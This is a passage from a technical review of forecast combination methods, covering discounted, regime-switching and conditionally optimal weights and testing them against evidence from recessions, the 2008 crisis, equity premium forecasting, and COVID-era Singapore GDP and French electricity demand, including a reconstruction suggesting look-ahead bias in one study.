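|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Modelling a large break clearly improves forecasts, even after five observations. Estimating a small break is worse than ignoring it, and exponential weights do better.

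Pesaran and colleagues also derived weights for a combiner who knows there was a break but not when. Averaging the step functions over all possible break dates gives a smooth curve that weights an observation n periods old roughly in proportion to ln(T/n), where T is the sample size. Discounting older observations gradually can therefore be sensible even if the change was abrupt. They also forecast GDP in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly, while the smooth weights and exponential weights performed much better than equal weights.

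### From observations to forecasters

Pesaran and colleagues' weights apply to data inside a model, not to forecasters. But the step-function result carries over quite directly to regression weights. With two forecasts and weights that sum to one,

outcome − forecast 2 = w × (forecast 1 − forecast 2) + error

so the combination weight w is the slope of a regression, and a change in the optimal weights is a break in that slope. When the error variance stays the same, each quarter after the break should count 1 + nφ² times as much as each of the n quarters before it. Here φ is the change in w, multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between the forecasts and divided by that of the error.

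How much the new data should count depends heavily on the size of the change, as two earlier examples show. If two forecasters with error variances of 1 and 1.2 and an error correlation of 0.8 swap variances, φ is 0.3. If the variances are 1 and 4 and the errors are uncorrelated, φ is 1.5. After 40 quarters of the old regime and four of the new one, the new quarters should supply 32% of the evidence in the first case and 90% in the second. A discount factor of 0.9 gives them 35% in both cases, which is about right for the small reversal but far too little for the large one. The small reversal is also below the range in the table, where estimating a break already did more harm than good.

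The exponential result applies less directly here, because Pesaran and colleagues derived it for a drifting mean. It can guide estimates of the average difference between two forecasters' squared errors. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, this difference averages 0.2 but has a standard deviation of 1.3 from quarter to quarter. A δ of 0.95 would be best if the average drifted by about 0.07 a quarter, enough to close the gap in about two years. Slower drift would require a longer memory. Even the best estimate of relative accuracy would not give the best weights, because it leaves out the correlation between the forecasters' errors.

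### Regime-switching weights

A combiner can also treat calm and crisis as recurring states with different optimal weights. Elliott and Timmermann proposed such a scheme in 2005, with weights that depend on a hidden state that switches over time. Each period, the combiner updates the probability of each state and uses these probabilities to set the next period's weights.

Suppose that A has an error variance of 1 in calm times and 4 in a crisis, that B has the reverse, and that their errors are uncorrelated. A crisis starts with 5% probability each quarter and lasts four quarters on average. If p is the probability of a crisis next quarter, the best weight on A is 0.8 − 0.6p. The table compares this weight with inverse weights using δ = 0.9, assuming that squared errors equal their expected values every quarter.

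| Quarters observed | Probability of crisis next quarter | A's weight, regime switching | A's weight, inverse form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long calm | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 1 crisis quarter | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2 crisis quarters | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 3 crisis quarters | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 4 crisis quarters | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4 crisis quarters, then 1 calm | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Regime switching adjusts faster in both directions because the model allows crises to begin and end. But even with the correct model and known parameters, A's weight falls below one half only after four crisis quarters, when the average crisis is over. Forecast errors alone are too noisy to identify the regime sooner. If an outside indicator, such as a sharp rise in borrowing costs, raised the probability of a crisis to one half in advance, A's weight would be 0.50 from the first crisis quarter.

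In practice, the combiner must also estimate the crisis weights from past crises. With eight crisis quarters, the standard error of the weight is about 0.16 in this example. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, it is about 0.60, far above the 0.22 at which estimated weights stop beating the simple average. These figures assume that the quarters are independent and that the next crisis resembles past ones. If the eight quarters come from a banking crisis and an oil shock, they may be a poor guide to who will forecast well in a different kind of crisis.

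### Conditionally optimal weights

Gibbs and Vasnev's conditionally optimal weights, published in final form in 2024, use predictions of each forecaster's next error. Radchenko and colleagues explain the method for two forecasts. The combiner predicts the errors b₁ and b₂ from any available information, such as past errors or variables that the forecasters left out. If the unpredictable parts of the errors have variances s₁² and s₂² and are uncorrelated, the best weight on forecast 1 is

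w = (s₂² + b₂² − b₁b₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

When both variances equal 1 and neither forecast has a predictable error, each forecast gets a weight of one half. If forecast 1 has a predictable error of −1 and forecast 2 has none, forecast 1's weight falls to one third. If the predictable errors are −3 and −1, forecast 1's weight is −0.17, which puts the combination beyond forecast 2, on the side away from forecast 1. Optimal weights can therefore be negative here even when the unpredictable errors are uncorrelated.

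This approach can respond before the next error occurs and does not have to sort history into regimes. But if the combiner can predict the errors, correcting the forecasts directly may work better than changing their weights. In the last example, the conditionally optimal weights give an expected squared error of 1.83, compared with 4.5 for the simple average. Adding the predicted errors to the forecasts and then taking a simple average gives 0.5. Weigt and Wilfling's method also corrects the forecasts this way.

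Both uses of the predictions require them to arrive in time. Predictions based only on past errors give no warning of a crisis that begins after a run of accurate forecasts. Predictions based on financial data could arrive sooner, but the combiner would need enough past crises to learn how those data relate to each forecaster's errors.

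## Evidence from recessions and the 2008 financial crisis

The three views differ on whether, at a turning point in the economy, a forecaster's recent accuracy predicts its accuracy over the next few quarters. If it does, discounted weights should beat the simple average in recessions.

### Does accuracy persist?

Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006), in *Persistence in Forecasting Performance and Conditional Combination Strategies*, ranked many models of the G7 economies by accuracy and found that those at the top and bottom tended to stay there. Their simplest strategy is an equal-weighted average of the forecasts from the quarter of models with the lowest past MSFE. A more elaborate one sorts the models into groups by past accuracy, averages the forecasts in each group, and estimates weights only for the group averages.

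Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, tried simple versions of both strategies on US data from 1970 to 2005. Nearly all of their 50 models were vector autoregressions, in which output, inflation and a short-term interest rate each depend on recent values of all three. The models allowed for change in different ways, such as using only the latest 15 years of data or letting coefficients drift. Clark and McCracken made the forecasts and set the weights using the output figures available at each date, which avoids the most common kind of look-ahead.

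The models' accuracy rankings in 1970–84 and 1985–2005 had a correlation of 0.53, so accurate models tended to remain accurate despite the large fall in economic volatility in the mid-1980s. But persistence over decades favours weights based on a long history of errors, and the next table suggests that recent errors added little. It gives each rule's average rank among 38 methods, over many variables, horizons and periods. A lower rank is better, and the simple average of all 50 models' forecasts ranked 14.5 on average.

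| Rule | All past errors | Last 10 years | Last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-MSFE weights | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Equal average of the best quarter of models | 12.6 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Best single model | 18.5 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| Regression on averages of the top two quarters | 25.2 | 27.8 | 33.0 |

Every rule did worse when it used a shorter history of forecast errors. Inverse-MSFE weights became only slightly less accurate, because they stay close to equal, but choosing the best model of the last five years did much worse than choosing the best model to date.

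### Discounted weights in real time

Clark and McCracken also tried inverse-MSFE weights with a discount factor of 0.95, which gives a half-life of just over three years. The table shows how much these weights changed the RMSFE relative to the simple average.

| Forecast | Period | Next quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1970–84 | 0.0% | −0.8% | −2.1% |
| GDP price inflation | 1970–84 | −0.2% | +0.2% | −1.0% |
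| Treasury bill rate | 1970–84 | +0.2% | −0.5% | −2.1% |
| GDP growth | 1985–2005 | −0.3% | −0.4% | −1.0% |
| GDP price inflation | 1985–2005 | −0.3% | −1.3% | −2.4% |
| Treasury bill rate | 1985–2005 | 0.0% | −0.1% | −2.3% |

There are 40 such comparisons, including forecasts for the current quarter and a second set of models that use consumer prices. The discounted weights had a lower RMSFE than the simple average in 28, a higher one in 9, and the same one in 3. They reduced it by 1–3% at the two-year horizon and made almost no difference at shorter ones. Clark and McCracken tested each method against a model that uses only the variable's own past, so they did not establish whether the differences from the simple average were statistically significant. The 40 comparisons also overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than 40 independent ones would be.

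Discounting older errors probably contributed very little to these gains. The discounted weights had an average rank of 12.8, slightly worse than the 12.0 for inverse-MSFE weights that counted all past errors equally.

The differences are small partly because the inverse form gives similar weights to models with similar errors. With 50 models, equal weights are 2% each. A model with an RMSFE 10% below the typical one gets about 2.5%, and a model 10% above it gets about 1.7%. This limits both the benefit of identifying good models and the harm from misidentifying them.

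An equal average of two forecasts had the best average rank, 6.4. One forecast came from the model that uses only the variable's own past, and the other from a vector autoregression that first subtracts a slow-moving trend from inflation and the interest rate. The trend is an exponentially smoothed average of inflation that moves 5% of the way toward the latest figure each quarter. Here, discounting old data inside a model was more useful than discounting old errors in the weights. Clark and McCracken had reasons from earlier research to include this pair, but picking the best of 38 methods still involves some hindsight.

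### When uncertainty changes

Squared errors don't capture changes in how uncertain a forecast should be, which are one kind of regime shift. Jore, Mitchell and Vahey, in *Combining forecast densities from VARs with uncertain instabilities*, extended Clark and McCracken's work from point forecasts to probability densities. The previously successful equal-weight pairs did not produce accurate densities for recent US data. Giving more weight to models that allowed for the fall in volatility improved the densities.

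Weights matter more here because that fall was so large. In Clark and McCracken's data, the RMSFE of the simplest model for next-quarter GDP growth dropped from 5.0 percentage points in 1970–84 to 1.8 in 1985–2005. Suppose two models make identical central forecasts after 1984, but one uses the old volatility and the other uses the new one. Their squared errors are the same, so any rule based on MSFE gives them equal weights. With normal densities, Bayes' rule typically multiplies the relative weight of the model with the new volatility by about 1.8 a quarter, or by more than 300 after ten quarters. Dynamic model averaging could therefore adapt quickly to a change in volatility that has no effect on inverse-MSFE weights.

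### Surges in inflation

US inflation surged twice between 1970 and 1984 and then fell. For this period, Clark and McCracken's discounted weights gave consumer price forecasts that were 0.2–0.3% less accurate than the simple average at horizons of up to a year. Two years ahead, they were 3% more accurate than the simple average but slightly less accurate than the model that used only past inflation. These figures combine the surges with the quieter years between them, so they don't show whether the weights helped as inflation rose or as it fell.

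Koop and Korobilis (2012), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied the Bayesian form of exponential weighting to quarterly US inflation. Evidence from five years ago counts 82% as much as new evidence with their discount factor of 0.99, and 36% as much with 0.95. Their forecasts were substantially better than those from simple regressions and from single models with drifting coefficients. These gains are weaker evidence for discounted weights than a direct comparison with the simple average would be, because dynamic model averaging changes both the coefficients and the weights, and a single model is easier to beat than an equal average of many.

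The inflation surge of 2021–23 shows how a long forecast horizon delays learning. Suppose the first surprising figure was for the second quarter of 2021 and became available in the third. A combiner forecasting a year ahead could first use that error in its forecast for the third quarter of 2022, just after US consumer price inflation had peaked. A combiner forecasting two years ahead could first use it in its forecast for the third quarter of 2023, when inflation had fallen most of the way back. By then, giving more weight to whoever had predicted high inflation could easily have made the forecast worse. Lee and Seregina's survey data include this surge, but their accuracy figures average it with calmer years.

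### Financial frictions in 2008

The financial crisis is a natural test because economists had competing models that differed in whether they included financial frictions, the obstacles that make borrowing more expensive when lenders worry about default. In *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016) combined two models of the US economy, one with these frictions and one without, to forecast output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. The model with frictions did better in periods of financial distress and worse in tranquil ones.

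Their method treats the weight on each model as a hidden quantity that drifts over time, and estimates it from the probabilities the models assigned to past outcomes. They found that the weights adjusted promptly to the changing environment, and that the resulting density forecasts were better than those from equal weights, fixed optimal weights or ordinary Bayesian model averaging. Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo (2015), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice under Decision-Based Model Combinations*, note that the approach works well for combining two models.

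An example shows why the speed of adjustment matters. Suppose that in each of 60 calm quarters, model A gives the outcome 10% more probability density than model B, which includes financial frictions. A crisis then begins, and B gives each outcome three times as much density as A does. The table shows B's weight at the start of each crisis quarter under dynamic model averaging.

| Crisis quarter | Equal weights | δ = 1 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 |
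|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 4th | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 6th | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The log score, a common measure of density forecasts, is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Over six crisis quarters, the total gain in log score over using A alone is 1.2 for δ = 1, 2.4 for δ = 0.99, 4.7 for δ = 0.95 and 4.2 for equal weights. Only δ = 0.95, the fastest of the three adaptive schemes, beats equal weights during the crisis. In the calm period, equal weights lose about 0.05 a quarter relative to A, while weights with δ = 0.95 eventually lose about 0.01 a quarter.

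The example leaves out noise, and adding it would make δ = 0.95 look worse. It also has only two models, with a large difference between them. Clark and McCracken's 50 models were similar, so moving the weights could improve the forecast much less. Del Negro and colleagues' positive result is therefore compatible with Clark and McCracken's near-tie. But the positive result depends on very few episodes of financial distress, of which 2008 is by far the largest.

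### The equity premium in recessions

Forecast combination has also been tested on the equity premium, the return on stocks above the return on safe government debt. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, argued that individual predictors have relationships with stock returns that are too unstable for any one predictor to be used alone. Combining the predictors' forecasts gave statistically significant gains over forecasting with the historical average return, and the gains were consistent over time. This result supports combining forecasts but does not favor any particular set of weights.

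Yin and Procasky's later study, *Robust Forecast Combination for Elusive Return Predictability*, evaluated forecasts separately in recessions and expansions. It used 14 simple models to forecast the monthly US equity premium from 1957 to 2017, each with one predictor, such as the dividend yield or an interest rate. The simple average of these forecasts reduced the MSFE by 2.2% in expansions and 4.6% in recessions, relative to forecasting a constant premium.

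The comparison included AFTER, the undiscounted exponential method, and two versions that reduce the influence of extreme errors. One uses absolute errors, and the other uses a Huber loss, which grows linearly rather than quadratically for large errors. The table converts the results into MSFEs relative to the simple average, so a figure below 1 means the method did better than the average.

| Method | Expansions | Recessions | 1957–2017 | 2005–2017 |
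|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTER | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Weights based on past precision | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| AFTER with absolute errors | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| AFTER with Huber loss | 1.007 | 0.972 | 0.998 | 1.005 |
| Previous best forecast | 1.159 | 0.988 | 1.111 | 1.068 |

AFTER performed almost the same as the simple average in both recessions and expansions. The version that uses absolute errors did half a percent better than the simple average in recessions. The Huber version did nearly 3% better in recessions and slightly worse in expansions. Yin and Procasky tested every method against the constant premium and found most of the combinations significantly better, but they did not test the combinations against each other.

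Following the previous best forecast was 1% better than the simple average in recessions and 16% worse in expansions. This fits the idea that recent accuracy is more informative when conditions are unusual. But the gain in recessions was far too small to offset the losses in other months, and a forecaster who wanted to use the rule only in recessions would have had to know when one was under way.

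Stock returns are a hard test for inverse-MSFE weights because no model can predict most of each month's return. If one model's MSFE is 2% lower than that of a constant-premium forecast and another's is 2% higher, their weights are 0.51 and 0.49. Changing the discount factor therefore has little effect on the combined forecast unless it makes the differences between the models' past errors much larger.

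Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo based the weights on how well an investor would have done by following each model's forecasts. They averaged each model's results with a discount factor of 0.95. The logarithm of the model's weight then follows changes in this average, with some random drift. Apart from the drift, this is the exponential form applied to a discounted average, with investment performance in place of squared error.

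For an investor with moderate risk aversion, this combination was worth almost one percentage point a year more in guaranteed return than any competing combination. The gains were larger when the individual models could adapt to changing coefficients and volatility. However, the method differs from its competitors in judging models by their usefulness to the investor, combining whole densities and letting the weights drift, so the result does not isolate the value of forgetting old performance.

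Faria and Verona (2024), in *Forecast combination in the frequency domain*, forecast the equity premium and GDP growth by treating fast and slow movements in a series separately, because a predictor may be useful for one and useless for the other. Their method was much more accurate than standard combination, and in a real-time test it captured sudden falls very well. This is encouraging for those who want to model the change itself, since a slowly moving average of past errors would struggle to anticipate an abrupt fall.

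### Where the gains come from

The difference between recessions and expansions also appears outside stock returns. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, compared dynamic factor models, which summarise a large set of indicators in a few common factors, with benchmark autoregressions on 216 US economic series. The forecasts covered 1985 to 2018 at horizons of one, two and four quarters.

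The factor models and the autoregressions both made larger errors in recessions. But for most series, the factor models had a large and statistically significant advantage in recessions and no significant advantage in expansions. Chauvet and Potter had found the same pattern for US GDP growth from 1992 to 2011, and Siliverstovs and Wochner showed that it extends to a wide range of other indicators.

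Two choices in the study could affect its estimates for crises. It used revised data, which a forecaster in 2008 would not have had. It also replaced extreme values, including those in the series it was forecasting, with the median of the previous five observations. This changed less than 0.25% of the data, but extreme values are most likely in crisis quarters, so the test may have left out some of the outcomes that were hardest to forecast.

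Siliverstovs and Wochner compared models, not combination weights, but their results illustrate the delay described earlier, because forecast errors from an expansion give little reason to favour the factor model before a recession begins.

US recessions since 1957 have lasted a little under a year on average, excluding the two-month recession of 2020, so the typical recession is over within four quarters. After four quarters of recession, the recession quarters make up 4% of the total discount weight when δ is 0.99, 19% when it is 0.95 and 34% when it is 0.9. Large errors increase their influence on the combination weights. If squared errors are nine times as large in a recession, its four quarters account for two thirds of the discounted loss at δ = 0.95.

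### What a full-sample average can hide

Most studies report one accuracy figure for the whole test period. For any two methods, the ratio of their MSFEs over the full sample is

full-sample ratio = (1 − s) × ratio in expansions + s × ratio in recessions

where s is recessions' share of the second method's total squared error. The weight on recessions therefore depends on the size of the errors as well as the number of recession quarters.

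Siliverstovs and Wochner's test period has 134 quarters, 11 of them in recession, counting from the quarter after each peak in activity. The table compares a new method with a benchmark in two hypothetical results for a sample of this kind. The benchmark's squared errors are nine times as large in recessions as in expansions in the first result, and the same size in both in the second.

| Recessions' share of squared error | MSFE ratio, expansions | MSFE ratio, recessions | MSFE ratio, full sample |
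|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 8% | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the new method is 11% better over the full sample but worse in 123 of the 134 quarters. In the second, it matches the benchmark over the full sample but is 30% worse in recessions. The full-sample ratio is correct in both cases, but it would mislead someone choosing a method for next quarter.

Siliverstovs and Wochner found that, for at least two thirds of the series, full-sample figures overstated the factor models' relative performance in expansions and understated it in recessions. They warn that a model can appear significantly better overall even when it is worse most of the time.

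Recessions covered only about one month in seven of the equity premium sample, but they must have supplied about 28% of the constant forecast's squared error for the full-sample results to match the separate results for recessions and expansions. The Huber version's 3% gain in recessions and 1% loss in expansions nearly cancel, leaving a full-sample gain of 0.2%.

Splitting the sample by official recession dates explains past performance but cannot set the weights in real time, because the committee that dates US recessions announces them months after they begin. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, instead propose tests in which the relative accuracy of two forecasts depends on economic variables. If the relevant variable is available promptly, a combiner could use the same relationship to choose weights, though the relationship would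 still have to hold in the next crisis.

### How few recessions there are

A long sample may contain hundreds of observations but only a few recessions. The United States had nine between 1957 and 2017, and three fell in Siliverstovs and Wochner's test period. Months or quarters in the same recession are not independent evidence, because the same shock may make the same forecaster more accurate throughout.

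A cautious test would count each recession as a single trial. If two methods are equally good, a given method has a one in eight chance of winning all three recessions in Siliverstovs and Wochner's period, so even a perfect record would not meet the usual 5% standard. With nine recessions, a method would have to win at least eight, because it would win seven or more by chance 9% of the time.

This test ignores the size of the wins, so it has less power than tests that use every quarter. But those tests can overstate the evidence if they treat each quarter of a long recession as independent. Extending the definition of a recession does not solve this problem. For forecasts four quarters ahead, Siliverstovs and Wochner added three quarters to the end of each recession, because annual growth stays low for some time after a recovery begins. That raises the number of recession quarters from 11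 to 20, but they still come from three recessions.

The recessions also differed. Those of the 1970s and early 1980s involved oil shocks and high inflation, the one in 2001 followed a stock market collapse, and the one in 2007–09 came with a banking crisis. The Huber version of AFTER had by far the largest advantage over the simple average across all recessions from 1957 to 2017. But Yin and Procasky found that its gains came mainly in the first half of the sample, and from 2005 to 2017, which includes the financial crisis, it was slightly worse than the simple average. Choosing it in 2005 for its record in earlier recessions would therefore not have improved forecasts over that period.

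## Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic: GDP, electricity demand and deaths

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted quarterly, weekly and daily series at the same time. Unlike recessions, it therefore allows a comparison of how well weights can follow recent accuracy when new outcomes arrive slowly versus quickly.

### Singapore's GDP

Attolico reports the most striking result in favour of exponential weights. He combined six models that estimate Singapore's quarterly GDP growth before the official figure is published, and tested them on the 26 quarters from 2017 to mid-2023. Three of the models, LASSO, ridge and elastic net, are regressions that shrink the coefficients on dozens of indicators, and LASSO and elastic net can set some to zero. Two others, principal component regression (PCR) and partial least squares (PLS), first condense the indicators into a few factors. The sixth, the gated recurrent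 unit (GRU), is a neural network that retains information from past quarters.

Attolico compared a simple average, weights based on the inverse of each model's RMSFE since 2017, and exponential weights. He ran the exponential weights with several learning rates and combined the resulting forecasts using a second layer of exponential weights. The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points of quarterly growth.

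| Forecast | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 to mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.63 | 5.10 | 1.43 |
| GRU | 0.64 | 5.45 | 1.30 |
| PLS | 0.76 | 2.30 | 1.67 |
| Elastic net | 0.77 | 1.89 | 1.48 |
| Ridge | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| PCR | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Simple average | 0.64 | 1.96 | 1.52 |
| Inverse-RMSFE weights | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Exponential weights | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.49 |

Exponential weights had an RMSFE of 0.610 in 2020, less than a third of the simple average's 1.963 and well below that of the best single model. Outside 2020, exponential weights were only slightly better than the simple average, with an RMSFE of 1.079 against 1.129, and inverse-RMSFE weights were slightly worse, at 1.146. The four quarters of 2020 account for 85% of the reduction in squared error from using exponential weights instead of the simple average. Attolico tested the combinations for statistical significance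 against three simpler benchmarks but not against each other.

The 2020 result is surprising given how the models ranked. PCR was the least accurate of the six before the pandemic, the most accurate in 2020 and the least accurate again afterwards. LASSO and GRU showed the opposite pattern. Weights based on the calm years should therefore have favoured LASSO and GRU when the crisis began.

### Did the weights know the outcome?

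The likely explanation is look-ahead, because Attolico's printed formula for the weights in quarter t includes the loss from quarter t itself, which nobody knows until the official growth figure arrives. His tables of weights fit the formula. He describes starting with equal weights, but the exponential weights listed for the first quarter of 2017 already range from 0.087 on ridge to 0.310 on LASSO. The inverse weights listed for the last quarter of 2019 match, to three decimals, those calculated from errors up to and including that quarter.

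This would be harmless if he had used each quarter's listed weights to forecast the next quarter, but the movement of the exponential weights in 2020 suggests that he did not. The weights on LASSO and GRU fell from 0.335 and 0.491 in the first quarter to 0.000 in the second, when the pandemic hit growth hardest.

Attolico's thesis does not give the quarterly forecasts or the results of lagging the weights by one quarter, so the following reconstruction is an inference from its published averages and weights.

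1. LASSO's absolute errors in 2020 add up to 12.8 and its squared errors to 104.2. Four misses can have those totals only if one of them is between 9.7 and 10.2 points. LASSO's inverse weight fell from 0.193 to 0.064 in the second quarter, so the big miss came then.
2. In the second quarter LASSO's inverse weight was 0.064 and GRU's was 0.071, so GRU's total squared error since 2017 was about 81% of LASSO's. That implies that GRU missed by about 9 points in that quarter.
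3. The two models missed in the same direction. In 2020 the six models had an average absolute error of 2.02. If LASSO and GRU had missed in opposite directions, their errors would have cancelled enough to bring the simple average's absolute error down to 1.27 or less. It was 1.42.
4. With the weights from the first quarter, the exponential combination would have missed the second quarter by about 0.335 × 10 + 0.491 × 9, or 7.8 points. The other four models could change this by only about 0.2, because they held 17% of the weight and missed by 1.5 points or less.

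Even if every other forecast were perfect, a miss of 7.8 in one quarter would give an RMSFE of 3.9 for 2020. Over all 26 quarters it would give about 1.5, compared with 1.29 for the simple average. Rounding in the published figures could change the miss by roughly half a point, which would not change either comparison.

The published accuracy also shows that Attolico did not lag the weights. The squared errors of his exponential combination add up to only 1.49 in 2020, so it cannot have missed any quarter by more than 1.2 points.

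The same method gives approximate forecast errors for the other models and for the third quarter. The table lists them with the exponential weights that a forecaster could have known in time.

| Model | Miss, 2nd quarter | Weight known beforehand | Miss, 3rd quarter | Weight known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 10 | 0.335 | 2 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 9 | 0.491 | 6 | 0.000 |
| Ridge | 1 | 0.042 | 3.6 | 0.168 |
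| Elastic net | 1 | 0.050 | 3.6 | 0.229 |
| PLS | 1 | 0.051 | 4.5 | 0.578 |
| PCR | 1.5 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.025 |

After two models failed in the second quarter, the weights would have moved from them to PLS, elastic net and ridge, which failed in the third. If those three missed in the same direction, the combination would have been off by about 4 points again. PCR first had the largest weight in the figures listed for the third quarter, but a forecaster could have used that weight only in the fourth, after the two quarters with the largest misses.

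Faster forgetting would probably not have helped in the second quarter. GRU's exponential weight rose from 0.356 to 0.491 after the first quarter of 2020, so its most recent record was also good. Lagged inverse-RMSFE weights would have been safer because they are closer to equal, but the combined forecast would still have missed by about half a point more than the simple average, which missed by roughly 3 points.

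The reconstruction depends on the accuracy of the published tables. Publishing the quarterly forecasts would settle the question, as would rerunning the code with each quarter's weights applied to the next quarter's forecasts. A rerun should also choose the models using only the data available at the time. Attolico started with nine models and dropped three, which had RMSFEs of 5.8 to 6.5 in 2020, based on a statistical test of errors that apparently came from the whole test period. Dropping them helped all three combinations, including the simple average.

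Both adaptive schemes were slow to adjust when calmer conditions returned, even with the look-ahead. PCR kept the largest weight in both until the first quarter of 2022, although it was the least accurate of the six models from 2021 to mid-2023. GRU was the most accurate in that period, but its inverse weight never rose above 0.12 because its 2020 errors still counted in full. PCR's larger weight did limited harm in the exponential scheme, whose weights had moved most of the way back to equality by early 2022, with 0.204 on PCR and 0.159 on each of the others.

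### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

Electricity producers get new data much more often. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied half-hourly national demand. They started from a generalised additive model (GAM), which sums the effects of recent demand and smooth effects of temperature, the time of year and other variables. The French electricity company EDF, where all three worked, uses such models as its main forecasting tool. Their error is usually about 1%, but it rose to about 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

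Obst and colleagues built several versions of the model that adapt as new data arrive. One re-estimates the size of each effect every day, giving exponentially less weight to older observations. Others use a Kalman filter, which assumes that these effects drift over time and adjusts its estimates after every forecast error. The assumed amount of drift determines how quickly the estimates adapt, much as a discount factor does. Some versions add a break at the start of the lockdown, which makes the filter adapt much faster for a short time. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to predict how French demand would change.

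They had 11 models and added a twelfth for the lockdown, "GAM Saturday", which treats every day as a Saturday. They added it because daily electricity demand during the lockdown resembled Saturday demand, with businesses closed and people at home.

They combined the forecasts with ML-Poly, which, like exponential weights, favours models that would have improved the combination's past forecasts. ML-Poly gives each model its own learning rate and updates it using only past performance, whereas exponential weights use a single rate chosen by the user.

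The table gives RMSFEs in megawatts. The Kalman filter (third row) was the best single model, or practically tied for best, in all three periods.

| Forecast | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, not adapted | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| GAM with exponential forgetting | 982 | 2,521 | 1,029 |
| Kalman filter told of the break | 979 | 1,902 | 854 |
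| GAM Saturday | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Combination without GAM Saturday | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| Combination with GAM Saturday | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

The combination was 3% worse than the best single model before the lockdown, 14% better in the first month of the lockdown, and 10% better from mid-April. Most of the improvement over the original GAM came from adapting the model itself, which cut the RMSFE by 36% in the first month and 51% from mid-April.

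In the first month, the combination beat the best single model only because it included GAM Saturday, the least accurate forecast. GAM Saturday had twice the RMSFE of the best model, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so the errors partly cancelled. Without it, the combination was 6% worse than the best single model. A rule that weights each model only by its own accuracy would have given GAM Saturday little influence. ML-Poly gave it a large weight because ML-Poly's weights depend on how much each model would improve the combination. Once the other models stopped overpredicting, including GAM Saturday raised the combination's error by 3%.

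The weights changed as soon as the lockdown began, partly because the rule had learned from errors and partly because six of the twelve models were new to the combination: GAM Saturday, the two filters with a break and the three models adapted to French or Italian lockdown data. Obst and colleagues gave each new model a weight of one twelfth, so the older models lost half of the total weight before any lockdown errors were available. Restarting the weights in this way was possible because a lockdown, unlike most recessions, has an official start date.

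From then on the weights followed performance over days and weeks. The model that used Italian data had an RMSFE of 1,984 on the first two days, compared with 2,674 for the Kalman filter with the break specified and 3,005 for the original GAM. The combination gave the Italian-data model a high weight early on. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April this model had an RMSFE of 2,713, much worse than the unadapted GAM. By then the weights had shifted to models that had learned from French data.

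Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, which makes every method look better than it would have been in practice. They also added GAM Saturday because lockdown demand was already known to resemble Saturday demand, so a forecaster on the first day of lockdown might not have thought of it. Their results show that a combination with changing weights can beat the best adaptive model, but not how much of the gain comes from changing the weights, because they did not report the simple average of the twelve models.

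### A forecasting competition after the first lockdowns

Two of the same researchers later won a competition that tested similar methods on new data (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021, *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*). Each morning, competitors forecast the next day's hourly electricity demand in an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 gigawatts. The test lasted 30 days, from 18 January to 16 February 2021. The organisers released new data only after each forecast, which prevented the look-ahead that probably affected the Singapore results.

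The next table shows mean absolute errors in megawatts for four types of model, each with several ways of adapting. De Vilmarest and Goude calculated these figures after the competition, using a tidied version of their method.

| Adaptation | Autoregression | Linear | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Filter without drift | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
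| Filter without drift, break in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Drift tuned on data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, with a break in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Faster drift, set from 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drift estimated as it goes | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
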